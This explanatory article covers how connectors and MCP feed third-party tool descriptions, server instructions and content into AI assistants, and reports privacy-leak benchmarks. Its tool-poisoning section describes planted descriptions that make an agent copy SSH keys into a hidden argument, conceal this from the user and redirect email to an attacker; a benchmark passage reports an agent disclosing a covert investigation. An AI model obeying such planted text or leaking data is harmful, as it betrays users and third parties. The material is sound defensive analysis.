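# Third-party connectors in AI assistants: data flows, untrusted content and user visibility

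## How a connector brings outside content into a model's context

A connector links an AI assistant like ChatGPT or Claude to an outside service, such as a mailbox, file store, calendar or issue tracker (a database where a team logs faults and tasks). When the connector is switched on, the assistant can look things up in the service while it answers. Often it can also make changes there, for example by sending a message or closing an issue. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) describes these two uses as "bringing in new context and letting users take actions".

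The language model inside the assistant can only read what a surrounding program gives it and write text in return. It cannot open a mailbox itself, so the program turns some of the model's text into requests to the connected service.

### What the model reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the sequence and repeats. The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, including text the user never sees.

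A connector adds outside text to a context that already contains text from several sources. The company that provides the assistant begins the context by telling the model how to behave, what to refuse and what today's date is. The user's messages follow, along with the model's earlier replies and the text of any file the user has uploaded.

The provider's instructions, the user's message and a connector's reply all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, because the model has no separate input for instructions. Providers add markers to show where the user's message and the connector's reply start, and they train models to give these parts different weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns the difference in weight from examples, which usually works but not always.

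A model's context has a lot of room for outside text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the context limit rose in February 2026 to 256,000 tokens for users who manually select ChatGPT's "Thinking" mode, with half of that for input. Those 128,000 input tokens are very roughly 95,000 English words, of which a user's own request might supply a dozen.

### Host, server and tool

The host is the application the user talks to, such as the ChatGPT or Claude app. It runs the model, puts the context together and manages the connectors. Each connection links the host to a server, a program that offers a service's data and functions. A server can run on the internet or on the user's own computer. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, supports both. Users add a remote server by its web address and install a local one as a "desktop extension". A tool is a single operation that a server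 offers, such as searching mail or deleting a file.

Most connectors now follow one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the M × N problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security. If five assistants must each connect to 200 services, developers have to write 1,000 separate integrations. With a shared standard, each assistant and service implements the protocol once, for 205 implementations in total.

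David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, and the first ready-made servers covered Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that the competing assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it by December 2025. Anthropic then passed the standard to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

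The current MCP specification is the fifth release and is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. Support in Claude was still rolling out that day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The main change is that MCP no longer has sessions. Each request from host to server is now self-contained and includes its own version number and capabilities.

A server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should now give the model an identifier, which becomes part of the model's context and which the model has to write into its next call. The release post for the Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than hiding the state in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool.

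The names for connectors have changed more than the mechanism has. In October 2025 OpenAI was still announcing a "Slack connector" for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's release notes, connectors began to appear in ChatGPT's directory as "apps" on 18 December 2025. A Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a package that can contain apps, "skills" (written instructions for a kind of task), or both. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to no outside service. In Claude, connectors are still called "connectors". Here, the word means any link between an assistant and an outside service, whatever the product calls it.

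### One request, step by step

Suppose a project manager uses an assistant with four connections switched on. The first two are to the team's issue tracker and a cloud drive with plans, contracts and meeting notes. The third is to a small outside company's technical search service, which the manager found online and added by its web address. The fourth is web search, which many hosts build in, and whose results reach the model in the same way. The manager types, "Write a status report on our open issues."

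This is an ordinary request. To show what a plugin can do, OpenAI uses nearly the same example, a weekly project update drawn from Slack and the issue tracker Linear.

Before the request, the manager signs in to the services, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without learning the user's password. The tracker shows a consent screen listing the scopes that the host wants, which are categories of access such as reading files or editing a calendar. If the manager agrees, the tracker issues the host a digital key.

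The model never receives that key. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company does not put credentials into prompts or other model inputs, which leaves an attacker little chance of extracting them from the model. The small search service may not need a sign-in, since it holds none of the manager's data.

Scopes limit what a connector can do, and the manager agreed to them without knowing which tasks would come later. A status report only requires reading issues, but if the manager also granted the right to edit and delete them, the connector still has that right while the assistant writes the report. A separate setting determines when the host stops to ask for approval, but OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that changing this setting does not change the access already granted.

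Next, the host sends each server a `tools/list` request to get a list of the tools it offers, under the current specification in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host can keep a copy of the list for a while instead of requesting it each time.

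The host then adds these entries to the context so that the model can use them. The manager asked about issues, but the model's input now also includes text about searching the drive and querying the outside search service. The connectors' makers wrote that text, which gives them some influence over what the model does next. Long lists also take up space in the context, so Anthropic has added a tool search feature for deployments with thousands of tools. With it, a host does not have to load every definition at the start.

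The model now has to pick a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompts. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where the program fixes which library function runs and when. In an application built on MCP, the model makes that choice by default while the application is running. ChatGPT users can name a plugin with an @ sign, but ChatGPT also uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. The manager didn't name one, and the model will probably choose the tracker because its tool description matches the word "issues".

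To make the call, the model writes a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and its arguments. Nobody typed those arguments. The model composed them from what was in the context, and they are also what leaves for the service. The host recognises the text as a call, applies its own rules, which may include asking the manager to approve, and sends it on. Stripped of version numbers and other administrative fields, the call and the tracker's reply look like this:

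```
CALL
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_issues",
    "arguments": { "project": "Website", "status": "open" } } }

REPLY
{ "result": {
    "content": [ {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "#412 Export fails on large files. High priority.
               Recovery plan is in the shared drive.
               #398 Login error E-1107. Reported by a customer.
               2 comments." } ],
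    "isError": false } }
```

This reply is only a few lines long, but a real one could include full descriptions and every comment on every issue. Servers can also return images, audio and links to further material. When a call fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the specification recommends that the host pass the error message to the model, which can then correct the call and try again. A failed call can therefore also bring outside text into the context.

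The host appends the reply to the context and runs the model again. The only change for the model is a longer input, which now includes the tracker's text in the same sequence as the provider's instructions and the manager's request.

A tool's reply often leads the model to make another call. Issue 412 mentions a recovery plan, so the model calls the drive's search tool and receives passages from the plan. In ChatGPT, according to the OpenAI whitepaper, only the retrieved passages go to the model, and the full file stays where it is. Issue 398 contains an error code, so the model sends the code to the small search service, gets back a few articles, and perhaps also tries a web search. Eventually the model writes prose instead of another call, and the host shows it to the manager as the status report.

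By that point the context holds eight words from the manager, along with text from colleagues who drafted the plan, a customer who reported a fault, people who wrote technical articles and the companies that supplied the tool descriptions.

### Separate servers, one context

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The full conversation history stays with the host, and each server should receive only the information it needs. In the example, the company behind the search service cannot access the cloud drive, and the tracker cannot access the manager's search requests.

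According to the same page, the host is also responsible for combining context from all its connections, so content from different servers is no longer separate. Passages from a confidential plan can sit a few lines away from a customer's comment. The model reads both and can copy words from either into its next call to any of the servers. Keeping the servers apart blocks direct access between them but doesn't stop text from one affecting how the model uses another. This is why Gaire and colleagues see a weakness in how many MCP implementations mix data and instructions without strong isolation.

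In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read, such as a document, an email or a tool's reply, so that the model acts on them as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need access to the assistant or the user's account, only a place to write text that the model will later retrieve. For the status report, an attacker could use the comment field of issue 398.

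### Live retrieval and synced indexes

In the process described so far, the assistant fetches all content when it needs it, which is called live retrieval. The model calls a tool, the server queries the service, and the reply reflects what the service holds at that time.

The alternative is a synced index, which the host builds in advance. The OpenAI whitepaper, dated June 2026, describes how this worked in ChatGPT. After the user or an administrator authorised the sync, the host copied the content the user was allowed to see and split it into chunks. It converted each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that later searches could match by meaning as well as wording. After the first full copy, the host checked hourly for new, changed and deleted files and for changes in permissions.

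With an index, the assistant could find material for the status report without sending the tracker a request at that moment. The text might be up to about an hour old, and a document that a colleague had just withdrawn could still turn up until the next update. The advantage was speed. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for school IT staff, recommended sync where faster retrieval mattered and advised against it for highly sensitive sources and apps still on trial.

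OpenAI has since withdrawn the feature. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* listed both administrator-managed and individually authorised app sync as no longer available, and pointed members to live access instead. Guidance from a few months earlier is out of date on this point. The difference between sync and live access still matters, because any host can build such an index, and a list of recent tool calls would not reveal that the host had copied the material beforehand.

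### Tasks that start with an event

The manager's status report began when a person typed a request. The model chose the tools, but the person was presumably there to read the result. Some hosts no longer require a person to start the task or be there to read the result.

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs that can run tasks on a schedule or in response to a trigger. OpenAI's list of supported triggers includes a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel and activity on a pull request (a proposed code change) in GitHub. Plugins can add others, such as an edit to a document or a reply in a thread. A user can also ask ChatGPT to monitor a Slack channel from an existing conversation. New messages then arrive in that conversation as people post them, so its context can grow while the user is away.

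Event-triggered tasks run under the same access rules as typed requests. A task can reach only the connected account and the information that the app's existing permissions allow. However, the user doesn't start each run. Suppose the manager creates a task that revises the status report whenever a customer email comes in. The manager may have written the instruction weeks ago, but the customer determines when the model runs and writes the new text it processes. If an action requires approval, the task pauses until the manager reviews it. Otherwise, the assistant may finish the new report before the manager opens the email.

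## What connectors tell the model, and how it changes after approval

The makers of the tracker, the drive and the search service had written part of the context before the model received the project manager's request for a status report. Unlike the issues and articles that came back later, their text is there before the first tool call, the manager usually doesn't see it, and it is meant to influence what the model does. It lets each maker address the model directly, and the maker can rewrite it after the manager has approved the connection.

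### Tool descriptions and input schemas

OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* advises developers to explain in a tool's description when the model should use it. Its example, a tool that lists projects, has a description beginning "Use this when the user wants to". This instruction works because the model reads it while choosing its next step. Developers can also word a description so that the model picks their tool over a rival's.

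The input schema determines what the model has to supply in a call. The weather example in the Model Context Protocol specification has only one field, `location`, described as "City name or zip code". If the small search service required a customer's name as well as an error code, the model would probably find the name in the tracker's reply and send it. A schema can restrict a field to numbers or a fixed list of values, but a free-text field can carry anything the model has read.

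OpenAI's *What is MCP?* says that the model takes in a developer's tool metadata "the same way it does for first-party connectors". So the manager's assistant receives the small company's description in the same form as one OpenAI wrote.

Names don't reliably distinguish the makers either. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two connected servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that the host add a prefix to tell them apart, but warns against relying on the server's own name for this, because two servers can have the same name. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the server reports its own name and the protocol doesn't verify it.

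### Server instructions

A tool description covers one tool. A connector can also send server instructions, which are plain text about how to use the server as a whole. They typically give the order in which to call tools, or a limit on requests per minute. Microsoft (2025) uses them in its server for the Azure cloud to steer models towards its recommended coding practices.

GitHub (2025) describes server instructions as acting "like a system prompt", the usual name for the provider's own instructions at the start of the context. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog recommends putting server instructions in the system prompt, though each host decides whether to do so. Models learn to give the system prompt more weight, so a host that follows this advice gives a connector's maker some of the authority that normally belongs to the provider.

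ChatGPT began reading server instructions in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, and uses them alongside the tool metadata. OpenAI tells developers to put the most important details in the first 512 characters.

The same post reports a small test of how much the instructions affect models' behavior. Two models reviewed code changes on GitHub in 40 sessions, half of them with instructions to follow a three-step procedure and leave comments on individual lines. GPT-5 mini followed the procedure in eight of ten sessions with the instructions and in two of ten without. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine of ten with them and in all ten without.

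modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice*, a note on an unofficial site, recalculated the statistics. If the instructions had no effect, a gap as large as GPT-5 mini's would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the two models together the figure is about 15%, too high to support a general claim. The test therefore shows that a few sentences from a connector's maker can change a model's working method when the model would not have chosen that method anyway. It covers one task and two models that are now more than a year old.

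The post also advises developers not to include advertising or general instructions about the model's behaviour, such as telling it to talk like a pirate. This is only advice, and a server can send any text. The post recommends that hosts show users what each server adds to the context and let them switch it off.

One of the post's examples of useful guidance is a database server's instruction for the model to save exported data with a tool from a different server. Such cross-references are often helpful because real tasks involve several services, but they also mean that a connector's text can legitimately direct how the model uses somebody else's connector.

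### Messages from widgets

Some connectors show interactive panels called widgets in the conversation, such as forms, maps or lists of search results. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* explains that in ChatGPT each widget runs in an isolated frame and exchanges messages with the host.

Some of these messages go from the app to the model without appearing as a visible turn in the conversation. OpenAI calls them whispers in its June 2026 whitepaper. Suppose the tracker displays its issues in a widget and the manager filters the list to high-priority ones. A whisper can pass that selection to the model, so that "close the second one" refers to the list on the screen. Without it, the manager would have to describe the filter.

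OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted third-party input and monitors them as it does users' prompts. Whispers give the connector no extra access and can't carry out actions by themselves. OpenAI also expects makers to send only what the task needs. But the maker's program writes the message, and the manager can't compare it with what they clicked. If a widget reported a different selection or added a sentence of advice, OpenAI's monitoring would have to catch it.

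OpenAI's *Reference* lists further routes from widget to model. A widget can request that ChatGPT post a message the widget supplies. It can also save its state in two parts, one for the model and one private. When the widget loads, the model receives a short summary of it from the connector's maker, which is meant to stop the assistant from describing what is already on the screen. A tool's result can also include data that goes to the widget but never to the model. The user and the model can therefore have different information, and the maker decides what each receives.

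### Content for the user, the assistant or both

MCP lets a server mark who a piece of content is meant for. Under Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the server can set `audience` to "user", "assistant" or both, and can add a priority between 0 and 1 and the time of the last change. These markings apply to resources, which are files or other data that a server makes available for the host to load, and to the individual blocks of a tool's reply.

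A tracker might mark a chart for the user and the underlying table of numbers for the assistant. These markings are hints that a host can ignore. If the host filters by them, "assistant" content can reach the model without appearing on the user's screen. If it doesn't, content meant only for the user may still enter the model's context.

The server chooses the audience markings, which indicate who the content is for, not who wrote it. The tracker can put the same marking on its own status message and on a comment a stranger left under issue 398. So an audience marking can't replace provenance, a record of where each piece of content came from.

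### Read-only and destructive labels

A server can also label what its tools do. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four labels that take a yes-or-no value. The first states whether a tool only reads, and the second whether its changes can be destructive, such as deleting a file. The third states whether repeating a call has any further effect, and the fourth whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does. If a server omits the labels, the defaults are that the tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call can have further effects, and that the tool deals with outside parties.

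Hosts can use the labels to decide when to ask for approval. A tool labelled read-only might run at once, while one labelled destructive brings up a dialog. But the tool's maker supplies the label, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

During the original design discussion, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a host could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines the labels as hints that hosts must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification leaves each host to decide which servers to trust.

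According to the blog post, most hosts treat a connector as trusted once it is installed. This greatly weakens the rule, because users have installed every connector they use. The post also found that, as of March 2026, many servers had no labels, hosts varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults, and no host showed the labels in its approval prompts. Proposals for further labels, covering trust and data sensitivity, were still drafts that spring.

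OpenAI requires developers to fill in three of the four labels, and uses them to decide when ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation. A false label could therefore keep ChatGPT from asking when it otherwise would. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to enforce access on their own servers as well, because a label doesn't prevent anything.

Even an accurate label covers only what happens when the tool runs. A tool that only reads data can still have a description that steers the model towards doing something else.

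### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool description. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, which develops security software for AI agents, described the attack in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). They tested it on Cursor, a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read files there.

The first experiment used a server with one tool, which added two numbers. The user saw a harmless addition tool, but the model received the full description, which contained instructions to open two files first and copy their contents into an extra argument of the call. One file held Cursor's connector settings, which often include keys for other services. The other was a private SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. The description also contained instructions not to mention the files and to talk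 about arithmetic.

Cursor's agent followed the description. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, and the user approved it, but the dialog showed a simplified summary that looked like a sum. Even the expanded view did not show the full argument, which contained the key.

The second experiment used a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The malicious tool's description contained the false claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent used the trusted tool to send the email to the attacker.

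The attack works even if the malicious tool never runs. A host that loads every tool description puts the attacker's text into the context as soon as the user connects the server, and the text stays there while the model uses other connectors. In the status report example, a sentence in the search service's description could change how the model searches the cloud drive. The record of tool calls would list the drive and perhaps the tracker, both of which the manager trusts. The search service would not appear in that record, so someone would have to read its tool description to find the cause.

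Invariant also warned of what it called a rug pull, in which a server offers a harmless description when the user approves it and later replaces that description with a malicious one. Cursor and similar hosts asked for approval when the user added a server, which gave no protection against a later change.

Both demonstrations used one host and the models of early 2025. They show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds, which later studies have measured. They also depended on what the assistant could access. An assistant that runs on its provider's computers can't open an SSH key on the user's laptop, though it may be able to read the user's mailbox through another connector. Invariant identified a more general weakness, which is that the model acts on the full text when users have approved only a summary.

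### How often connectors change

Connector drift is a change to a connector's tools, permissions or instructions after someone has approved it. A rug pull depends on an attacker making such a change, but honest makers also change their connectors all the time to add features, fix mistakes and reword descriptions that models misinterpreted.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* measured it. The company followed 2,517 connectors in ChatGPT and Claude for six weeks, from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and found changes in 931 of them, or 37%. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for such changes, so it has an interest in large numbers. It broke the changes down as follows:

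| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools with different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began to send server instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors with new network addresses | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |
| Connectors available in new places, such as a desktop app or a widget | 8 |

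The headline rate of one change every nine minutes for six weeks comes to about 6,700 changes, but the rows of the table add up to only about 3,900. Some of those overlap, since a read-only connector that gains a write tool also counts among the new tools. PromptArmor doesn't explain the remaining 2,800 or so. The itemised changes alone would average one about every 15 minutes.

The interval also depends on how many connectors the company watched. The 6,700 changes in six weeks average between two and three per connector, and 63% of the connectors had none. Changes were concentrated among a few vendors. The 18 busiest accounted for about 1,900, including 310 from the monitoring company Datadog.

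Many of the changes may be minor, since PromptArmor counts a corrected spelling mistake in a tool's description the same as a new rule about when to use the tool. It warns that a description could change from telling the model not to call a tool with sensitive data to telling it to call the tool every time, but it names no connector where this happened.

ChatGPT only began to read server instructions in May 2026, and PromptArmor's count starts from zero early that month, so some of the 283 connectors with new instructions may already have been sending the same text to other hosts. Even so, by the end of June ChatGPT's model could receive a kind of text from these connectors that it hadn't received when users approved the connection.

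PromptArmor accepts that most makers use the instructions to help the model with their tools. It gives a connector called Aleph as a counterexample. Aleph's instructions tell the model to call a feedback tool whenever results are wrong, incomplete or awkward to obtain. A developer has good reason to want such reports, but the user didn't ask for one, and the model would write it from its context, which could include confidential material the user was working on.

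The 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools, 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, are under 1% of the total, but they may matter most. Someone who approved one because it could only read now has a connector that also has tools to create, edit or delete.

The connector for Dropbox, the file-storage service, changed in nearly every way PromptArmor measured. It grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. The number labeled destructive went from 0 to 4. The connector also began to send server instructions, and its permission scopes rose from 0 to 8. It probably just hadn't listed its scopes before, since it must have had permission to write to someone's Dropbox. Slack's jump from 1 scope to 34 may have a similar explanation.

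Users will notice some of these changes. If a new tool needs a scope that the user never granted, the existing authorization doesn't cover it. For custom connectors, according to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT stops the call and has the user sign in again when scopes have changed. A new tool that fits within the old scopes needs no new sign-in, so a user who granted broad access at first will see fewer signs that a connector has added tools than one who granted little.

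### How much text three connectors add

According to PromptArmor, the average connector had 10.5 tools in ChatGPT and 15.4 in Claude at the end of June 2026. With three average connectors, a user's model has to read the text for roughly 31 tools in ChatGPT or 46 in Claude.

Tool entries vary in length, so this estimate uses an assumed range of 100 to 300 tokens for the name, description and schema together. The lower end fits a one-sentence description with one or two fields, and the higher end fits a paragraph with half a dozen. If each connector also sends 512 characters of server instructions, each adds about 130 tokens. The total is between 3,500 tokens (31 short entries) and 14,000 tokens (46 long ones), or very roughly 2,600 to 10,500 English words.

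Popular connectors can be much larger than the average. At the end of the study, Dropbox had 24 tools, Slack had 32 and Google Drive had 47. On the same assumptions, those three would add about 11,000 to 31,000 tokens.

All of this assumes the host loads every definition in advance. Anthropic's tool search, which loads them on demand, could reduce the total to a small fraction. Glama's *MCP Server Instructions & Best Practices Guide* notes that Anthropic's small Haiku models don't support tool search, so on-demand loading depends on the model as well as the host. Loading on demand would also help against the second of Invariant's attacks, because a description the host never loads can't affect how the model uses another tool. The makers' wording would still matter, since the search matches the task against the names and descriptions they wrote.

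### Review before listing

Users mostly find connectors in a directory, and may assume that the company that runs it has checked them. Anthropic uses three labels to show how far it has reviewed a connector. It scans every submitted connector automatically and by default lists it as "Community", which means nobody at Anthropic has reviewed it in depth. A connector that an automated assessment flags as highly useful may then get a closer review, in which reviewers test each tool, and receive the "Verified" label. A "Custom" connector is one that a user added by its address, like the manager's search service, and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it at all.

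A Verified label offers less assurance about security than its name suggests. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described these connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". The current version says that Anthropic has tested them for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". The review checklist for developers does cover prompt-injection patterns as well as tool design, according to the index of Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*.

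Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. Claude can suggest connectors when they seem relevant to a conversation, and Anthropic automatically includes every directory entry in these suggestions. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

A review before listing can't cover changes made afterward. Anthropic warns that the developer controls the tools and can change them at any time, and advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how the tools behave. This is hard for users who can't see the tool descriptions. OpenAI also reviews plugins before publication, and asks developers to keep published tool names and schemas compatible with earlier versions. This protects users from broken connectors, but a developer can comply and still add tools or reword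 their descriptions.

### Version pinning and settings for new actions

Invariant's remedy for later changes was version pinning. When the user approves a connector, the host calculates a hash of each tool description, a short code that changes if even one character of the description does. Before the model uses the tool again, the host recalculates the hash and compares it with the original. If they differ, the host can block the tool or ask for a new approval.

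The hash used for pinning covers the text the server sends, but not the program behind it. If a connector runs on its maker's computers, the maker can change what a tool does without changing its description. If it runs on the user's machine, the host can pin the software as well.

The other problem is the number of changes. PromptArmor counted 122 for Slack, 97 for GitHub and 87 for Dropbox in six weeks. An organisation that used all three would have to review about seven changes a day to cover them all, and most would probably be harmless. Pinning is more practical if the host lets trivial edits through and asks for approval only when a connector gains access or the meaning of its instructions changes, but then the host has to tell the two kinds of change apart.

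MCP gives hosts only part of what they need to detect changes after approval. A host can subscribe to a notice that a server's tool list has changed, but the notice doesn't include the change, so the host must fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. Server instructions have no such notice, according to *Server Instructions in Practice*. A host that keeps a saved copy of the instructions finds the new text only when the copy expires or the host checks for changes.

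ChatGPT's closest equivalent to pinning applies to the custom connectors that organisations add themselves. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, an administrator must approve new or modified tools before anyone can use them.

For connectors from the directory, administrators choose in advance how to handle actions that a maker adds later. (OpenAI's help page for administrators uses "actions" for what MCP calls tools.) Administrators can enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or keep new actions off until someone has reviewed them. Some connectors don't support these controls, so administrators can only decide who may use those connectors. Connectors are off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers and on by default for Business customers.

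Administrators can easily choose the least cautious option without noticing. When an administrator allows both read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects the setting that automatically enables every action added in future. An administrator who did this for Dropbox in mid-May, when it had 8 tools, would have had 24 available by the end of June without making another decision. OpenAI's reason for the automatic settings is that they save administrators work and keep connectors up to date, which is useful when a maker adds tools every week.

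Allowing only new read actions is a middle course, but it depends on classifying tools correctly. If the classification relies on the maker's own label, a write tool mislabelled as read-only would be allowed. Even a tool that is read-only adds a new description to the model's context.

As OpenAI describes them, these settings apply only to added actions. A maker who rewrites an existing tool's description or starts sending server instructions adds no actions. So an administrator could keep every new action off and still have connectors whose text to the model has changed completely since approval.

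## Where the user's data goes when a connector is used

Connectors also send text out. To find help with issue 398, the project manager's assistant had to reveal to the small search service that somebody was seeing error E-1107. Even a read-only tool receives a query, which the model writes from whatever is in its context.

### A search query is a disclosure

If the model searches for "E-1107 login failure Harlow Bank after March migration", the search company learns the name of a customer and what that customer was doing in March. It would learn very little from a search for "E-1107" alone. But the longer query may well find a better article, so the model could send it in the ordinary course of helping the user, without an attacker being involved.

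Several queries can also reveal more together than any one of them does, which is called the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measured this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined a company's internal documents with the web. Each answer supplied a name or number needed for the next question, so the AI agent often had to search the web right after reading something private. A second model saw only the web queries and tried to infer the company's private facts. In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer, Lee's Market, and then for something involving the figure 15%. No single query shows that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer can infer it from all three.

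When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Adding a warning about leaks to the agent's instructions only reduced this to 25.5%. Training the model purely to answer better raised it to 51.8%, partly because the model then sent more queries. Training that also penalised leaks cut it to 6.5%, and the model's queries named the company 16.8% of the time instead of 42.9%. The model still solved more tasks than before (58.1%, up from 48.7%), so much of the original leakage evidently had not helped the search.

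The 34% figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude, because Gurung and colleagues tested only open models, designed the tasks so that private facts would feed into searches, and let the observer see every query in order. A company that answers one query in ten would see much less. But the figure also depends on how capable the observer is. On a set of 100 tasks, leakage from the untrained model rose from 38% to 52% when Claude Opus 4.7 did the observing and judging.

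An agent's selections can disclose as much about a user as the text it types. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The prompts mixed details the task needed with details it didn't, such as a recent divorce in a request for glucose test strips. Over 1,080 runs with three older OpenAI models, the agents disclosed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks, filters and scrolling as through typed text. Removing those details beforehand improved task success by up to 17.9%. A connector call involves no scrolling, but the model still fills in filters and categories, which the service receives.

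### What makes a flow unexpected

Some disclosure is the whole point of a connector, so a definition of privacy as secrecy doesn't help much here. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more useful one in 2004. Her theory, contextual integrity, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information and describes each flow by five things:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person or organisation the information is about
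- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle

As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts the rule, a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five fit the norms of the setting.

When the customer reported the login error, the customer was the sender, the manager's team was the recipient, and the terms were that the team would use the details to fix the fault. If the assistant copies the customer's name into a search query, the type of information and the subject stay the same, but the recipient is now a search company the customer has never heard of, on terms the customer never agreed to. A flow is unexpected if at least one of these five elements differs from what the people concerned would expect.

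The manager's consent isn't enough, because much of what the assistant reads is about other people. The manager authorised the tracker and the search service, but the customer and the colleague whose comments are in the recovery plan authorised neither.

### How well agents respect these norms

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) tested this over longer stretches of work in *PrivacyFlow*. Their benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, in which an agent handles somebody's email, calendar, notes and social media posts. New messages arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the agent has to infer from context who they are. Every task can be completed without revealing a sensitive fact to anyone not on its list.

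Six models did the tasks with no instruction beyond being a helpful assistant. They avoided a detected violation in 68.1% (Kimi K2) to 89.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences of about six tasks. The sequence figure was 38.3% for GPT-5.4 and 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop is about what one would expect if mistakes fell at random, since a model that avoids violations in 89.5% of tasks would avoid them in about 51% of six-task sequences. A model with a fairly good record on single requests can therefore still leak data in most weeks of use.

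Users would have little reason to notice the leaks, because between 85.6% and 92.3% of them came in tasks that the agent otherwise completed as asked. In a pilot with another agent, OpenClaw, the user wanted to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee. The agent told that employee about a covert investigation, and presumably scheduled the meeting as well.

A simple instruction to protect privacy changed the per-task results by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. Making the model plan each disclosure first worked better. It had to note where each piece of information came from, consider what the recipient could infer from it, and remove anything unnecessary for the task. This raised the share of clean sequences by 22 to 55 points, but the agents completed less of the work, and GPT-5.4 sought to consult the user in 89.4% of tasks.

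*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents writing office messages to a colleague or outsider in 125 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent had to include four pieces of information the recipient needed and leave out four that the recipient shouldn't have. The share of cases in which a model disclosed at least one item it should have withheld ranged from 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3). DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the needed information tended to leak more as well, though the correlation was modest (0.40).

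Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates, and messages to outsiders generally leaked less than internal ones. GPT-5 leaked in 36% of messages to superiors and about 17% of those to outsiders. The higher rate is a concern for the project manager, since status reports usually go to superiors.

Language models wrote the fictional data for both tests and graded the results. Staab and colleagues deliberately placed sensitive facts next to the ones the agent needed, which made leaks harder to avoid than in an average inbox. Several of the models tested are no longer their makers' best. The percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates of leak rates in today's products, but two separate teams found frequent leaks in ordinary tasks even though nobody was trying to cause them.

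### What ChatGPT sends to an app

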